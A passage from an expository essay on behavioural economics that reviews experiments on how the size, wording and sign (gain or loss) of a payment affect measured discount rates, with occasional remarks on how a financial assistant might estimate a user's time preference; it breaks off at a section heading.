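Andersen and colleagues suspect that earlier experimenters found large effects partly because they used small amounts and let people fill in their own answers. With a fixed cost of one dollar for waiting 30 days, the yearly rate is 116 percent on $10 and 12 percent on $100. (Those are rates before compounding. With compounding, $10 would grow by 219 percent in a year and $100 by 13 percent.)

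Rounding has the same consequence even if the person's true rate is the same for every amount. At 10 percent a year, $3 now is worth $3.02 in 30 days, but few people would write $3.02. Someone who answers in whole dollars would write $4, because $3 would include nothing for waiting, and the experimenter would calculate a rate of 352 percent. For $28, the exact answer is $28.23. Rounding it up to $29 gives a calculated rate of 43 percent. In the experiment by Benhabib and colleagues, 95.6 percent of the 1,620 answers were in whole dollars.

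This is a good objection to experiments with a few dollars and a few weeks, but it is much weaker when the interest due is larger than the unit people round to. At 10 percent interest, Thaler's $15 prize would grow to $16.50 in a year. Rounding up to the next five dollars would give $20, but the median answer was $60.

The effect also appears when people choose between stated payments, which leave them nothing to round. Rasmussen and colleagues report it both in computerised tasks and in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a fixed list of choices. Andersen and colleagues themselves describe two paid experiments of this kind. Holcomb and Nelson offered 101 business students interest of 3 percent a day, and 56 percent were willing to wait two weeks when the amount was $5, compared with 87 percent when it was $17. Two weeks' interest on $5 is more than $2, which is too much for rounding to explain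 the result, although some students may not have thought it worth the trouble. In Yoram Halevy's experiment, students wanted on average $10.59 in a week in place of $10 now, and $103.70 in place of $100, so the weekly rate fell from 5.9 to 3.7 percent.

The comparison with Kris Kirby's auctions makes the Danish effect look smaller than it is. Kirby had people bid their own money for $10 or $20 arriving within a month. In one group, the average discount rates were 5.6 percent a day for the $10 and 3.6 percent for the $20. Andersen and colleagues compound these over a year to 43 billion and 40 million percent, and note that the first is more than 1,000 times the second. But that gap comes from compounding the rates 365 times, and the daily rates differ only by a factor of about 1.5. Kirby's two other groups gave similar ratios.

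A factor of one and a half is still far more than the Danes showed, though the amounts differed twofold in both Kirby's study and the Danish one. So the narrow range of amounts in Denmark isn't the whole reason for the small effect there. The Danish amounts were also much larger, and the participants were ordinary adults instead of people from around a college.

### Dividing a budget between two dates

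An experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands tested amounts just below the Danish ones. The researchers gave each of 203 students budgets of €20, €40, €60, €80 and €160 to divide between two dates four weeks apart. Money put on the later date kept its full value, while money put on the earlier date lost up to 30 percent, so waiting paid a return of 0 to 43 percent. One student in ten received the outcome of one decision. Everyone also got €5 by bank transfer on each date, so that choosing the later date didn't add the trouble of an extra payment.

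Researchers can separate a person's discount rate from the curvature of her utility by asking her to divide a budget between two dates, but not by asking her to choose between two single payments. The average share she puts on the later date reflects her discount rate, and how strongly that share responds to the return reflects the curvature. A person with nearly linear utility moves the whole budget to whichever date offers the better deal, while a person with strongly curved utility keeps some money on each date.

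As the budget rose from €20 to €160, the estimated discount rate fell from 70 percent a year to 52, 38, 37 and then 24 percent, and utility became closer to linear. Together, the two changes imply a measured rate of 106 percent for a single payment of €20 and 26 percent for one of €160. The yearly rates are imprecise because the researchers had to extrapolate from four weeks. At €20, the true discount rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 114 percent. The differences between budgets are more reliable because every student faced all five budgets.

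The change in curvature complicates the Danish method, which uses lotteries to correct for curvature. In gambles, people usually become relatively more cautious as the stakes rise, which would imply more curvature at larger amounts, but the Tilburg students showed less. If the two kinds of curvature change in opposite directions as amounts rise, a correction based on lotteries could distort the comparison between amounts that it was meant to improve.

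The Tilburg researchers suggest that a student treats €20 as part of this week's spending and €160 as an addition to savings. She has little reason to spread savings evenly over two dates, so she chooses the better return. On this account her preferences needn't differ between the two amounts; she only takes more of her other money into account when the amount is large. This explanation would support the one-function claim, but only for the change in curvature. The discount rate also fell for the larger amount, even when the researchers estimated how much other money the students took into account instead of assuming a figure.

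The effect of amount was as strong among the 109 students whose earlier date was four weeks away as among the 94 who could be paid that day. This counts against the explanation Benhabib and colleagues proposed, a fixed cost of delay, because that cost cancels out when both payments are in the future. Andersen and colleagues found no support for a fixed cost among the 413 Danes either.

The effect also does not appear in everyone. As the budget grew, the discount rate mostly fell for 37 percent of the students and mostly rose for 15 percent. The researchers detected no change for 43 percent, but many of these students put their whole budget on one date so often that a change would have been hard to see.

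### From $10 to $25,000

Nobody seems to have paid people amounts ranging from a restaurant bill to a year's salary, so evidence on wide ranges comes from imagined money. In Green, Myerson and McFadden (1997), in *Rate of temporal discounting decreases with amount of reward*, people chose between immediate and delayed rewards of up to $100,000. Andersen and colleagues list the yearly rates for the 20 students who took part:

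| Amount | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 75% | 39% | 18% | 8% |
| $2,000 | 21% | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| $25,000 | 12% | 9% | 8% | 6% |

The amount has a large effect on the discount rate over three months and almost none over twenty years. Over one year, most of the fall in the rate occurs as the amount rises from $100 to $2,000.

The experiments used very different ranges of amounts, so the next table compares them by how much the measured rate falls each time the amount doubles. This comparison assumes that the rate falls by the same proportion at every doubling within a range. The rates are continuously compounded, and the Thaler and Green figures are for a delay of one year.

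| Experiment | Range of amounts | Money | Fall in the rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby | $10 to $20 | Real | 31 to 41% |
| Halevy | $10 to $100 | Real | 13% |
| Tilburg students | €20 to €160 | Real | 38% (30% after correcting for curvature) |
| Thaler | $15 to $250 | Imagined | 29% |
| Green and colleagues | $100 to $2,000 | Imagined | 24% |
| Andersen and colleagues, means | $300 to $600 | Real | 4% (12% after correcting for curvature) |
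| Thaler | $250 to $3,000 | Imagined | 4% |
| Green and colleagues | $2,000 to $25,000 | Imagined | 8% |

The Danish result hardly contradicts Thaler's, because Andersen and colleagues happened to choose amounts at which his respondents' rates had also nearly stopped falling. The comparison is rough, since prices more than doubled between 1981 and 2009 and his $250 was worth about as much as their 3,000 kroner. It is also unclear where the effect fades. The Tilburg estimates fell by about a quarter between €20 and €40 and by more than a third between €80 and €160, so the effect showed no sign of fading just below the Danish range, which starts at around €200. Perhaps students and the general population differ, or perhaps the Danish effect is larger than 4 percent, which an experiment of that size can't exclude.

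For payments of up to about $100, doubling the amount probably lowers the discount rate by between an eighth and two fifths. For payments of several hundred dollars or more, the fall is probably less than a tenth. Andersen and colleagues see no reason to apply different rates within the range they tested, which is fair. They add that if the result also held for much larger amounts, the same rate could be used for a small tax refund and a mortgage. Extending the result that far would need separate evidence, because small falls accumulate with each doubling. If each doubling lowered the rate by 4 percent of its value, a rate of 25 percent on 1,500 kroner would be about 17 percent on 1.5 million.

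Evidence from large, real payments is scarce. All 16 studies in *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* used hypothetical rewards. *Intertemporal choice experiments and large-stakes behavior* (Aycinena, Blazsek and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to providing it. The researchers gave a standard experiment to about 400 Guatemalan recipients of cash transfers, which are government payments to poor households, and also asked how they would like to receive a payment worth around 10 percent of their yearly income. People who were more patient in the small choices tended to prefer more patient plans for the large payment. This supports the claim that patience about money is a single trait, but the correlation doesn't establish what discount rate to use for the large payment.

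An assistant that has learned a discount rate from one amount can err in either direction, but one error costs more than the other. Suppose a user's one-year rates match those of Green's students, and an assistant has only seen her choose between payments of about $100. It would apply her 39 percent rate for those payments and take $25,000 now over $30,000 in a year. By her own 9 percent rate for large amounts she should wait, so the mistake costs her about $2,500 in present value. An assistant that had learned only the 9 percent rate would wait a year for $110 instead of taking $100 now, which costs her at most about $25. An assistant will see small payments most often, but the rates it learns from them are the least safe to apply to anything else.

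## The same offers worded as amounts, interest or percentages

An assistant could ask a user whether she would rather have $700 now or wait three years for an extra $88. It could also describe the $88 as "an extra 12 percent" or "4 percent interest a year". Apart from rounding, the three offers are identical. If she really cares less about the future when the amount is small, the magnitude effect should be equally strong in all three wordings. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, put such offers to about 1,500 people and found that the effect was much weaker when they expressed the extra money as an interest rate.

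### Three wordings of one offer

The participants belonged to an online panel run by Yale's School of Management. They made hypothetical choices between a sum now (either $700 or $70,000) and a larger amount after one or three years. Later experiments added a ten-year delay. The larger amount included interest at one of three yearly rates, and the researchers counted how often people chose to wait.

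In the first experiment, 373 people considered offers of 4, 8 and 16 percent a year. One group read the interest rate and the others read amounts in dollars. As the amount rose from $700 to $70,000, the share of patient choices rose from 24 to 57 percent among those who read dollar amounts, but only from 44 to 58 percent among those who read the interest rate.

The second experiment had 630 participants. The table gives the percentage of patient choices in the three groups whose offers used the word "invest".

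| Wording | $700, 1 year | $700, 3 years | $700, 10 years | $70,000, 1 year | $70,000, 3 years | $70,000, 10 years | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dollars | 23 | 20 | 30 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 40 |
| Total percentage | 35 | 42 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 | 21 |
| Yearly interest rate | 50 | 43 | 39 | 65 | 55 | 48 | 12 |

Stating the interest rate instead of the dollars more than doubled the share of patient choices when the amount was $700 and the delay was one year. For $70,000, it made no difference over one year and reduced the share of patient choices over three and ten years. So stating the rate doesn't simply help people notice a good deal, because then they would have accepted more of the large offers too.

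Some of the drop over ten years may come from people failing to compound. At 16 percent, $70,000 grows to about $309,000 in ten years, but someone who multiplies 16 by ten will expect $182,000. Failing to compound can't explain the weaker magnitude effect, which already appears at one year, when there is nothing to compound. The one-year gap between the two amounts was 43 points when the offers were worded in dollars and 15 points when they were worded as a rate.

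For $700, people waited in 35 percent of choices when offered "an additional 4 percent in 1 year" and in 50 percent when offered "a 4 percent annual interest rate for 1 year". That is a large difference for groups of about 125, but it did not recur in the fourth experiment, which had 265 participants and higher rates. Adding the word "invest" to the dollar offers also raised the share of patient choices about $70,000 over one year from 47 to 66 percent.

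In the third experiment, 219 people saw dollars, an interest rate or both ("an additional $42 (6% interest per year)"). The gap between the two amounts was 35 points with dollars, 13 with the rate and 23 with both, roughly halfway between the other two. If the rate corrected a mistake, people who saw both should have answered like those who saw only the rate.

In each experiment, stating the rate removed between half and two thirds of the magnitude effect. The rest could reflect a real preference, or the fixed cost of waiting that Benhabib and colleagues proposed. But that cost is the same whether the offer is stated in dollars or percentages, so it can't explain the part that disappeared.

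### When people fill in the answer themselves

People choosing between stated offers may go by whichever number stands out. Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori (2022), in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, therefore used Thaler's method of having participants supply the number themselves. They asked people in Britain to imagine that the government owed them £15 or £1,500 in overpaid tax, and to write down the bonus that would make waiting three months as good as being paid immediately. Some answered in pounds and others as a percentage.

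In the first study, people who answered in pounds wanted a bonus that was on average 43 percentage points higher for the smaller amount. The difference was 32 points among people who answered in percent. A second study with clearer instructions found differences of 71 points for pounds and 33 for percent, and a third, which used amounts of £45 and £1,300, found 40 and 8. Answering in percent also weakened the effect in all three studies that asked about tax debts instead of refunds.

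These averages are imprecise because a few people wrote down very large bonuses. In the first study, the 95 percent interval for the percentage group runs from minus 28 to 93 points. Anvari and colleagues dropped their planned significance tests and compared effect sizes instead, so the best evidence is that all six comparisons went the same way.

People who answer in percent can easily see that 50 percent on one amount and 10 percent on another look inconsistent, and may adjust the second answer. To rule this out, the researchers looked at only the first answer each person gave in the third study. The percentages for the two amounts then differed by 60 points when people answered in pounds, with no detectable difference when they answered in percent. Rounding can't explain the 60-point difference either. If everyone who answered in pounds had rounded up to the next £5, that would have added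 at most 11 points to the bonus on £45.

### Comparing the money and comparing the wait

Read and colleagues suggest that people compare the two options directly, without working out what each is worth to them now. An offer of $110 in a year instead of $100 now adds $10. If both amounts are doubled, waiting a year adds $20, so the larger offer looks better to someone comparing dollars, though the two offers look alike to someone who reads "10 percent" both times. On this account, the wording changes people's answers because it changes which comparison is easiest.

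Scholten and Read (2010), in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, turned direct comparison into a formal model. A person is indifferent between a smaller amount x at time s and a larger amount y at time t when

κ[w(t) − w(s)] = v(y) − v(x).

The right side is the extra money, measured by how much it matters to her, and the left side is the extra wait. The function w gives each delay a weight, and κ sets how much each unit of waiting counts against the money. She waits if the right side is larger.

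Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*. Suppose someone needs 100 units of value to make up for waiting a year, and a dollar is worth one unit to her when the amounts are around $100 but half a unit when they are around $1,000. She is then indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year, and between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year. With continuous compounding, her measured rates are 69 and 18 percent, even though she needs the same 100 units in both cases. If offered $1,000 now or $1,150 in a year, she takes the $1,000, because the extra $150 is worth only 75 units. She would wait for $1,250, because the extra $250 is worth 125 units.

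The unified model adds a time bias, a reaction to having to wait at all, however long the wait is. For gains, it works much like Benhabib and colleagues' fixed cost.

Because the trade-off model subtracts values instead of dividing them, it doesn't need the unusual value function that Loewenstein and Prelec's model requires. Scholten and Read propose an ordinary one that flattens as amounts grow:

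v(x) = ln(1 + γx)/γ.

With γ at 0.0056, this function exactly reproduces Thaler's one-year medians for the $15 and $250 prizes. For the $3,000 prize, it predicts a median of $3,744, while the actual median was $4,000.

At first sight, such a person has no discount rate for an assistant to extract. But the assistant could extract one anyway. With this value function, taking exponentials of both sides of the model turns it into

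(x + 177) = 0.81 × (y + 177)

for a wait of one year from now, where 177 is 1/γ in dollars. This is a discounting model with a discount function of 0.81 at one year, and it predicts exactly the same choices between a payment now and a payment in a year. If the trade-off model is right about how she decides, however, the 0.81 only summarises how she compares amounts of money with lengths of time. It doesn't measure how much weight she gives to her well-being next year.

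Telling the two accounts apart takes choices that discounting can't explain. Scholten and Read asked 196 people to choose between $100 in 19 months and $118 in 22 months, and 60 percent took the earlier payment. These people wanted more than $18 extra to wait three months. If they discount earlier months at least as steeply as later ones, and each extra dollar adds no more value than the one before, they should want more than $36 extra to wait six months. But when the choice was between $100 in 16 months and $136 in 22 months, 62 percent of the whole group took the later payment. Scholten and Read think people see little reason to wait for $118 because it seems much the same as $100, while $136 seems clearly better.

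Two thirds of the respondents gave the same kind of answer both times, so the anomaly comes from a minority. But of those who switched, 55 moved towards waiting and 12 moved the other way, an imbalance that random mistakes would not produce.

In another of Scholten and Read's experiments, some people's choices were circular. With amounts between $510 and $590, 44 of 205 people would wait for more money at each step but refused the same total wait for the same total gain. Only 25 did so when the amounts were between $26 and $31. No discount function can fit circular choices, because a discount function ranks the options from best to worst. But the six choices were close, so mistakes were easy to make, and some of the 44 may just have been careless.

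### Wording the wait

How the delay is described matters too. People discount less when an offer names the date of the later payment instead of the number of weeks until it arrives. Researchers call this the date/delay effect, and it has held up in many replications. Read and colleagues mention that people are also more patient when the offer gives the age they will be when the later payment arrives, or spells out that taking $100 now means getting nothing in a year.

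One explanation is that a date seems closer than the same period given in days. *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) tested this without mentioning money. Participants saw pairs such as "21 days" and "January 29" and had six seconds to decide which period was shorter. Dates seemed about 17 percent closer in the first experiment, which had 140 participants, and 7 percent closer in the second, which had 80. Bröder and Krauß trust the second figure more because the pairs covered a wider range and half the participants had to pick the longer period instead, which ruled out a habit of picking the date.

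If a year felt 7 percent shorter and nothing else changed, a measured rate of 35 percent would fall only to about 33 percent. Bröder and Krauß leave open whether misjudged time accounts for the whole effect. That error would at least be easy to correct, since an assistant can count the days accurately.

### Imprecise valuation

Perhaps people do value each option separately but do it badly. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, start from a person who cares about the future as much as the present but can only guess how good a future reward will be. Her guesses get noisier the further ahead she looks. She therefore relies partly on her expectations about rewards in general, which the model puts at zero on average. Her best estimate of a reward at delay t is then her guess multiplied by

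1/(1 + kt),

where k is the noise in her guesses per unit of time, divided by how much rewards usually vary. This is the hyperbolic formula, although she has no time preference at all.

Gershman and Bhui's own addition is that she can reduce the noise by thinking harder, and that larger rewards are worth more thought. Under their assumptions,

k = 1/(βr),

where r is the size of the later reward and β measures how much the stakes increase her effort. Larger rewards therefore have a lower k.

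Thaler's medians provide a check on this formula. If β is 1/180 per dollar and year, she wants $60 in a year instead of the $15 prize now, as his respondents did. The formula gives $371 for the $250 prize, close to the median of $350. But it gives only $3,170 for the $3,000 prize, a return of 6 percent, when respondents wanted 33 percent. In the formula, each doubling of the amount halves k, a faster fall than in any of the experiments compared above. Noise may therefore explain much of the impatience about small amounts, but something else has to explain why people still want a substantial return on large ones.

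The formula also assumes that she expects a typical future reward to be worth $0. If she expected $50 instead, noise would pull her estimate of a later $15 up towards $50. She would then be too patient about small amounts, which is the opposite of the magnitude effect.

Gershman and Bhui tested the theory mainly through its prediction that people answer more erratically about small amounts. They first reanalysed answers from 1,382 people who had said how much they would want in a month instead of an amount between $20 and $2,000 now. Both the average k and its spread were larger for small amounts. Asking people to justify their answer in two or three sentences reduced both, mostly for small amounts. This fits the theory, but because k is rarely negative, its spread would tend to shrink with its average under almost any theory.

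They also fitted several models to the choices of 1,284 Mexican students, and theirs did best even though it had only two free parameters. In a new experiment with 221 people, they varied how widely the rewards were spread. As the theory predicted, this changed the amount's effect on the consistency of choices but not its effect on k. But the model that best fitted that experiment was a hyperbola whose k and consistency both varied with the amount, and it doesn't explain why they vary. All the choices were hypothetical. Gershman and Bhui also acknowledge that their model can't explain why some people prefer to take a loss early, because in the model noise makes a later loss seem smaller.

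There is better evidence that mistakes affect how measured rates change with delay. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave people tasks that required the same kind of calculation as valuing a delayed payment but paid out at once. People's valuations followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as they do for delayed payments. The pattern was stronger in people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently, and when the researchers made the problems more complicated. *Complexity and Time* is about delay, not amount, so it makes it more plausible that the magnitude effect comes from mistakes but doesn't show that it does.

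The form of the question should matter as well if valuations are imprecise. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people's answers as moving towards the middle of the range when a comparison is hard. In the model, someone who discounts exponentially looks hyperbolic if she states an amount, and shows the reverse pattern if she states a delay. In earlier work, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their valuations were also more likely to follow expert advice, which is some reason to think they did not regard their first answer as a settled preference.

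### Self-control

Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018) argue instead, in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, that an immediate reward tempts people whatever its size, and that people make the effort to resist only when the stakes seem high enough. An earlier paper, *More Is Meaningful*, reported that frontal brain areas involved in control were more active in difficult decisions, especially when the amounts were large. Hunger, which goes with weaker self-control, made people less patient about large amounts, and having to justify a decision made them more patient about small ones. Both shrank the magnitude effect.

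In 2018 the researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of these areas. The magnitude effect shrank in 26 of 27 participants, mainly because they became less patient about large amounts. Ballard and colleagues see this as evidence against the value-function explanation. They argue that if larger amounts simply had a more elastic value, disrupting control should have affected large and small amounts alike. This argument assumes that the pulses did not affect valuation, an assumption based on earlier studies of the same area.

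These results don't clearly favour self-control over imprecise valuation. The justification data that Gershman and Bhui reanalysed came from the same research group, and thinking harder about large amounts would produce nearly the same behaviour as exercising more self-control over them. Ballard and colleagues list imagining future rewards among the things that control makes possible. They also accept that their findings fit a rival explanation, in which people judge an offer by similar experiences they remember. People usually have to wait for large payments such as salaries, so a month would seem shorter for $2,000 than for $20.

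The wording experiments are hard to explain by self-control alone. A choice about $70,000 is important whether it is worded in dollars or percentages, yet stating the interest rate made people less willing to wait three or ten years for the money. Direct comparison explains this more easily, but it doesn't obviously explain why hunger or magnetic pulses would matter. Both processes probably contribute. People compare whatever numbers are in the offer, and how carefully they do so depends on the stakes and their state at the time.

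### How stable a rate has to be

Read and colleagues decline to name any wording that elicits a person's true discount rate. A reasonable minimum test for an assistant to apply is whether the same person gives about the same rate when she sees dollars, a total percentage or a yearly rate, and when she sees a date or a number of days. "About the same" can mean that rewording the question changes her answer no more than repeating it does. Wölbert and Riedl found that measures of patience are stable over time, but that doesn't show that people would pass this test, because someone could reliably give 10 percent when she sees interest rates and 25 percent when she sees dollars. The wording experiments don't show how many people would pass either, because they gave different wordings to different groups.

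An assistant can often act for someone whose discount rate changes with the wording. If her two rates are 10 and 25 percent, it should accept a return of 30 percent for her and refuse one of 5 percent, because both rates lead to the same decision. The wording changes the decision only for returns between 10 and 25 percent, and for those the assistant should show her both versions and ask. If she settles on an answer and later gives it again in either wording, the assistant has better reason to treat it as her own than either of her first two.

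Showing people both versions won't always settle which one to rely on. Read and colleagues report that, in earlier work, people who saw both a date and a delay chose just like people who saw only the delay. People who saw both dollars and an interest rate fell, on average, between those who saw only one or the other, but we can't tell from a group average whether each person compromised or some followed the dollars and others the rate.

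Even a perfectly stable discount rate may be weak evidence of time preference. In the economic theory that Read and colleagues describe, someone who saves at 3 percent should accept any safe offer that pays more, because she can draw on her savings if she wants to spend sooner. Her discount rate would then be 3 percent for every amount and wording, however impatient she was, because it would be her bank's interest rate.

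## Why people discount losses less than gains

Someone who earns 3 percent a year on her savings should put off every bill that grows by less than that, because she can keep the difference. If she cares less about the future than about the present, she has a second reason to wait. Yet many people pay at once even when waiting is free. In *Waiting is painful*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022) had 329 college students choose between now and later for the same amount of money, from 10 to 10,000 yuan, with delays of three days to a year. Students who stood to gain the money chose to wait only 5 percent of the time, while students who stood to lose it chose to lose it now 41 percent of the time. The low rate of waiting for gains suggests that few of these answers were careless, but some of the 41 percent may have come from students who didn't mind either way and had to pick something.

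### What a rate means for a loss

For a loss, the measured discount rate is the yearly percentage increase someone would accept in order to pay later. If she is indifferent between paying $100 now and $110 in a year, her rate is 10 percent. If her rate is zero, she would pay nothing extra to postpone the bill. If her rate is negative, she would rather pay $100 now than $100 in a year, and would wait only if the later bill fell to, say, $95.

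By this convention, a patient person waits for larger gains but pays losses at once. A low discount rate for losses could therefore mean that she cares a lot about her future self, who would otherwise have to pay a larger bill, or just that she wants to get the payment over with.

Many questionnaires cannot record a negative discount rate, because the later loss is always the larger one. Someone who would pay extra to settle a bill now gives the same answers as someone whose rate is just above zero. Hardisty (2011) points out in *Temporal Discounting of Losses* that this hides part of the difference between gains and losses.

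### Four versions of one choice

Most decisions outside the laboratory mix gains and losses. A smoker gets pleasure now and perhaps illness later, and exercise takes effort now and improves health later. Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, tested whether questions that also mix gains and losses would measure patience better. They recruited 7,000 people online and gave each of them one of four sets of 17 hypothetical choices. In the pure-gain set, people chose between receiving $100 in three months and receiving an amount today that ranged from $25 to $105. In the pure-loss set, they chose between paying those amounts. The researchers made the mixed sets by adding either a $25 loss or a $25 gain today to both options, which should not change the choices of anyone whose utility is linear.

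| Version | Example | Patient choices out of 17 | Amount today equivalent to $100 in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Receive $50 today, or receive $100 later | 10.3 | $74 |
| Loss now, gain later | Receive $25 today, or pay $25 today and receive $100 later | 11.3 | $79 |
| Gain now, loss later | Pay $25 today, or receive $25 today and pay $100 later | 13.5 | $90 |
| Loss | Pay $50 today, or pay $100 later | 13.7 | $91 |

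The last column converts the average number of patient choices into dollars, leaving out the $25. People would accept $74 today in place of $100 in three months, but they would pay as much as $91 today to avoid paying $100 in three months. With continuous compounding, the yearly discount rates are about 120 percent for the gain and 38 percent for the loss.

The answers depended mainly on whether the delayed $100 was a gain or a loss, and adding or taking away $25 today changed them little. Having to pay $25 today raised the immediate amount that people valued the same as receiving the delayed $100 from $74 to $79. If losses counted double, as loss aversion predicts, the payment would have made waiting less attractive and lowered that amount to $49.

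Mansell and colleagues excluded about a tenth of the people who faced a delayed gain and more than a fifth of those who faced a delayed loss, mostly because they answered inconsistently or seemed to have read losses as gains. This imbalance could distort the comparison, but in a pilot study with 3,200 people, the conclusions were similar when the researchers included everyone.

Questions that mixed a gain with a loss did not predict behaviour better than questions about gains alone. In the main study, Mansell and colleagues correlated the answers with 17 self-reported behaviours, such as saving, smoking and going to the dentist. The average correlation was 0.10 for the pure-gain version, 0.09 for pure losses, 0.08 for a loss now and a gain later, and 0.05 for a gain now and a loss later. No version predicted any behaviour significantly better than the pure-gain version did. The highest single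 correlation, 0.28, was between the pure-loss version and paying credit card bills late. The mixed questions may have been too confusing, since people took 70 seconds over the version with a gain now and a loss later, compared with 37 seconds over the pure-gain version.

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1 percent of the variation, so none of the versions predicts an individual's behavior well. A measure can also rank people correctly while giving the wrong rate. An assistant that asked only about gains could predict who tends to pay late about as well as this kind of question allows, but it would apply a discount rate of 120 percent to a bill when the right rate was 38 percent.

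### Measuring utility separately

Loewenstein and Prelec explain why people discount losses less than gains with a single discount function and a value function that is more elastic for losses. *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses* (Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt, 2010) tested this by measuring the utility of money without assuming its shape. The 67 participants were students in Rotterdam, and the amounts were hypothetical.

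Each student first compared two packages. One offered an even chance of €500 now and a sure payment in a year, and the other offered an even chance of €2,000 now and nothing in a year. The researchers adjusted the sure payment until the student found the packages equally good, which took €570 for the median student. They then added a sure €570, also paid in a year, to the second package, and the sure payment in the first had to rise to €1,020 to make the packages equally good again. Both increases made up for the same difference between the gambles, so going from nothing to €570 must add as much utility as going from €570 to €1,020, however much the student discounts next year. Six steps of this kind gave a utility scale that ended at €3,780.

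The researchers then asked students what amount now would be as good as the top amount later. If a student named €3,030, the fifth step, the later payment had five sixths of the utility it would have had immediately, so the discount function at that delay was 0.83. The researchers repeated the procedure with losses.

The median discount rates were between 8 and 13 percent a year for gains and between 5 and 7 percent for losses, depending on the delay. As Loewenstein and Prelec proposed, utility was slightly more elastic for losses, at about 0.97 compared with 0.84 for gains. But this difference in curvature explains only a little of the gap between the measured rates. If people discounted both gains and losses at 6 percent, it would produce measured rates of 7.1 percent for gains and 6.2 percent for losses.

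*Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon, 2013), a follow-up with 65 students and amounts of up to €500, gave less clear-cut results. Its model fitted much better when gains and losses could have different discount functions. The yearly rates were similar at first, at 18 percent for gains and 15 percent for losses, but averaged 12 and 7 percent over five years. The median student valued €200 in a year at €181 now, whether it was a gain or a loss. The procedure recorded these answers in steps of €12.50, so it could have missed a small difference. The median student valued €500 in five years at €297 now if it was a gain and €391 if it was a loss.

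Students who discounted gains steeply also tended to discount losses steeply. The correlation between their starting rates for gains and losses was 0.70, which is good evidence for the claim that discounting is one trait within the domain of money. But there was almost no correlation between how quickly a student's rate fell with delay for gains and how quickly it fell for losses.

In both experiments, the discount function includes everything that changes with delay except the utility of the money itself. If a student disliked having a €4,500 debt ahead of her, her measured discount rate for losses would be lower. So although the experiments rule out utility curvature as the main explanation, they don't establish that people care about future losses and gains to different degrees.

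### Delaying a payment and bringing it forward

Another explanation is that the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. Thaler's question about fines, for example, took paying now as the starting point. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite Shelley, who found no gap between gains and losses when the question presented neither date as the normal one. But Abdellaoui and colleagues still found a gap when they asked questions that were neutral in this sense.

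Appelt, Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, varied the starting point. Some of their 607 American participants imagined a $50 gift certificate or parking fine due now, which they could exchange for a larger one in three months. Others imagined a $75 gift certificate or fine due in three months, which they could exchange for a smaller one now. People tended to stay with the date they were given. They were more impatient about a gain when they could delay it than when they could bring it forward. The opposite was true of fines. People whose fine was due now tended to pay it now, which counts as a low discount rate, while those whose fine was due later tended to wait.

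Appelt and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people form a preference by thinking of reasons for each option. They start with the option they already have, and this makes it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. Participants typed their thoughts before choosing. When the money was due now, they listed more thoughts in favour of acting now, and listed them earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers told some people to list reasons for the alternative first, and the effect of the starting date disappeared.

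Reversing the order of reasons did not eliminate the gap between gains and losses. The average discount rate, k, was 0.94 a year for gains and 0.18 for losses with reasons in the usual order, and 0.94 and 0.42 with the order reversed. The rise from 0.18 to 0.42 could be chance in groups of this size, and the researchers had excluded 55 percent of the participants, many for failing an attention check. The order of reasons may contribute to the gap, but it doesn't explain most of it.

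Whatever the starting date, people typed earlier and more frequent thoughts about acting now when they faced a loss, which suggests a different explanation.

### Dread

The economist George Loewenstein argued in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987) that people get pleasure from looking forward to good things, which he called savouring, and displeasure from the prospect of bad ones, which he called dread. Dread may make someone want to get an unpleasant experience over with, even if they discount the future.

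A simple version of the idea uses the discount function φ from before. Paying an amount L after a delay t costs a person

φ(t)L + W

today, where W is the unpleasantness of having the bill ahead of her, measured in today's dollars. She pays at once if W is greater than [1 − φ(t)]L. For a $250 bill and a φ of 0.95 at one year, $12.50 of dread is enough, or about a dollar a month.

People will accept a worse outcome to avoid waiting for it. In a survey Hardisty describes, about two thirds of 56 students would rather eat nine mealworms today than nine next week, and more than half of those still preferred today if they could eat only eight next week. Savouring seems to be weaker than this dread. Of 103 people asked what they would pay for a kiss from their favourite film star, only six would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one tonight.

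In a larger study, Hardisty and his co-authors asked 169 people about ten good and ten bad events, from a restaurant meal to the amputation of a leg. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated anticipating the good events 18 on average and anticipating the bad ones −45. For all twenty events, people who minded the wait more also wanted the event sooner, even after the researchers allowed for how good or bad they expected it to be. People said when they wanted each event before they rated the wait, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their answer. Dread also didn't always make people want to get a bad event over with, since most wanted to put off the amputation even though it had the worst rating for anticipation, −63.

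In *Kisses vs. Shocks*, Hardisty and Weber describe waiting for something good as a mixture of pleasure and frustration, and waiting for something bad as simply unpleasant. They report that this imbalance explains part of the sign effect and remains after controlling for loss aversion, so it seems to be distinct from loss aversion.

Survey evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) reports that the displeasure of anticipating a loss outweighs the pleasure of anticipating an equal gain, and Popular Science gives the ratio as more than six to one. People with a stronger imbalance were also less willing to wait for gains. This would be expected if they dislike waiting itself, because that dislike raises the measured discount rate for gains and lowers it for losses.

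### Small losses and large ones

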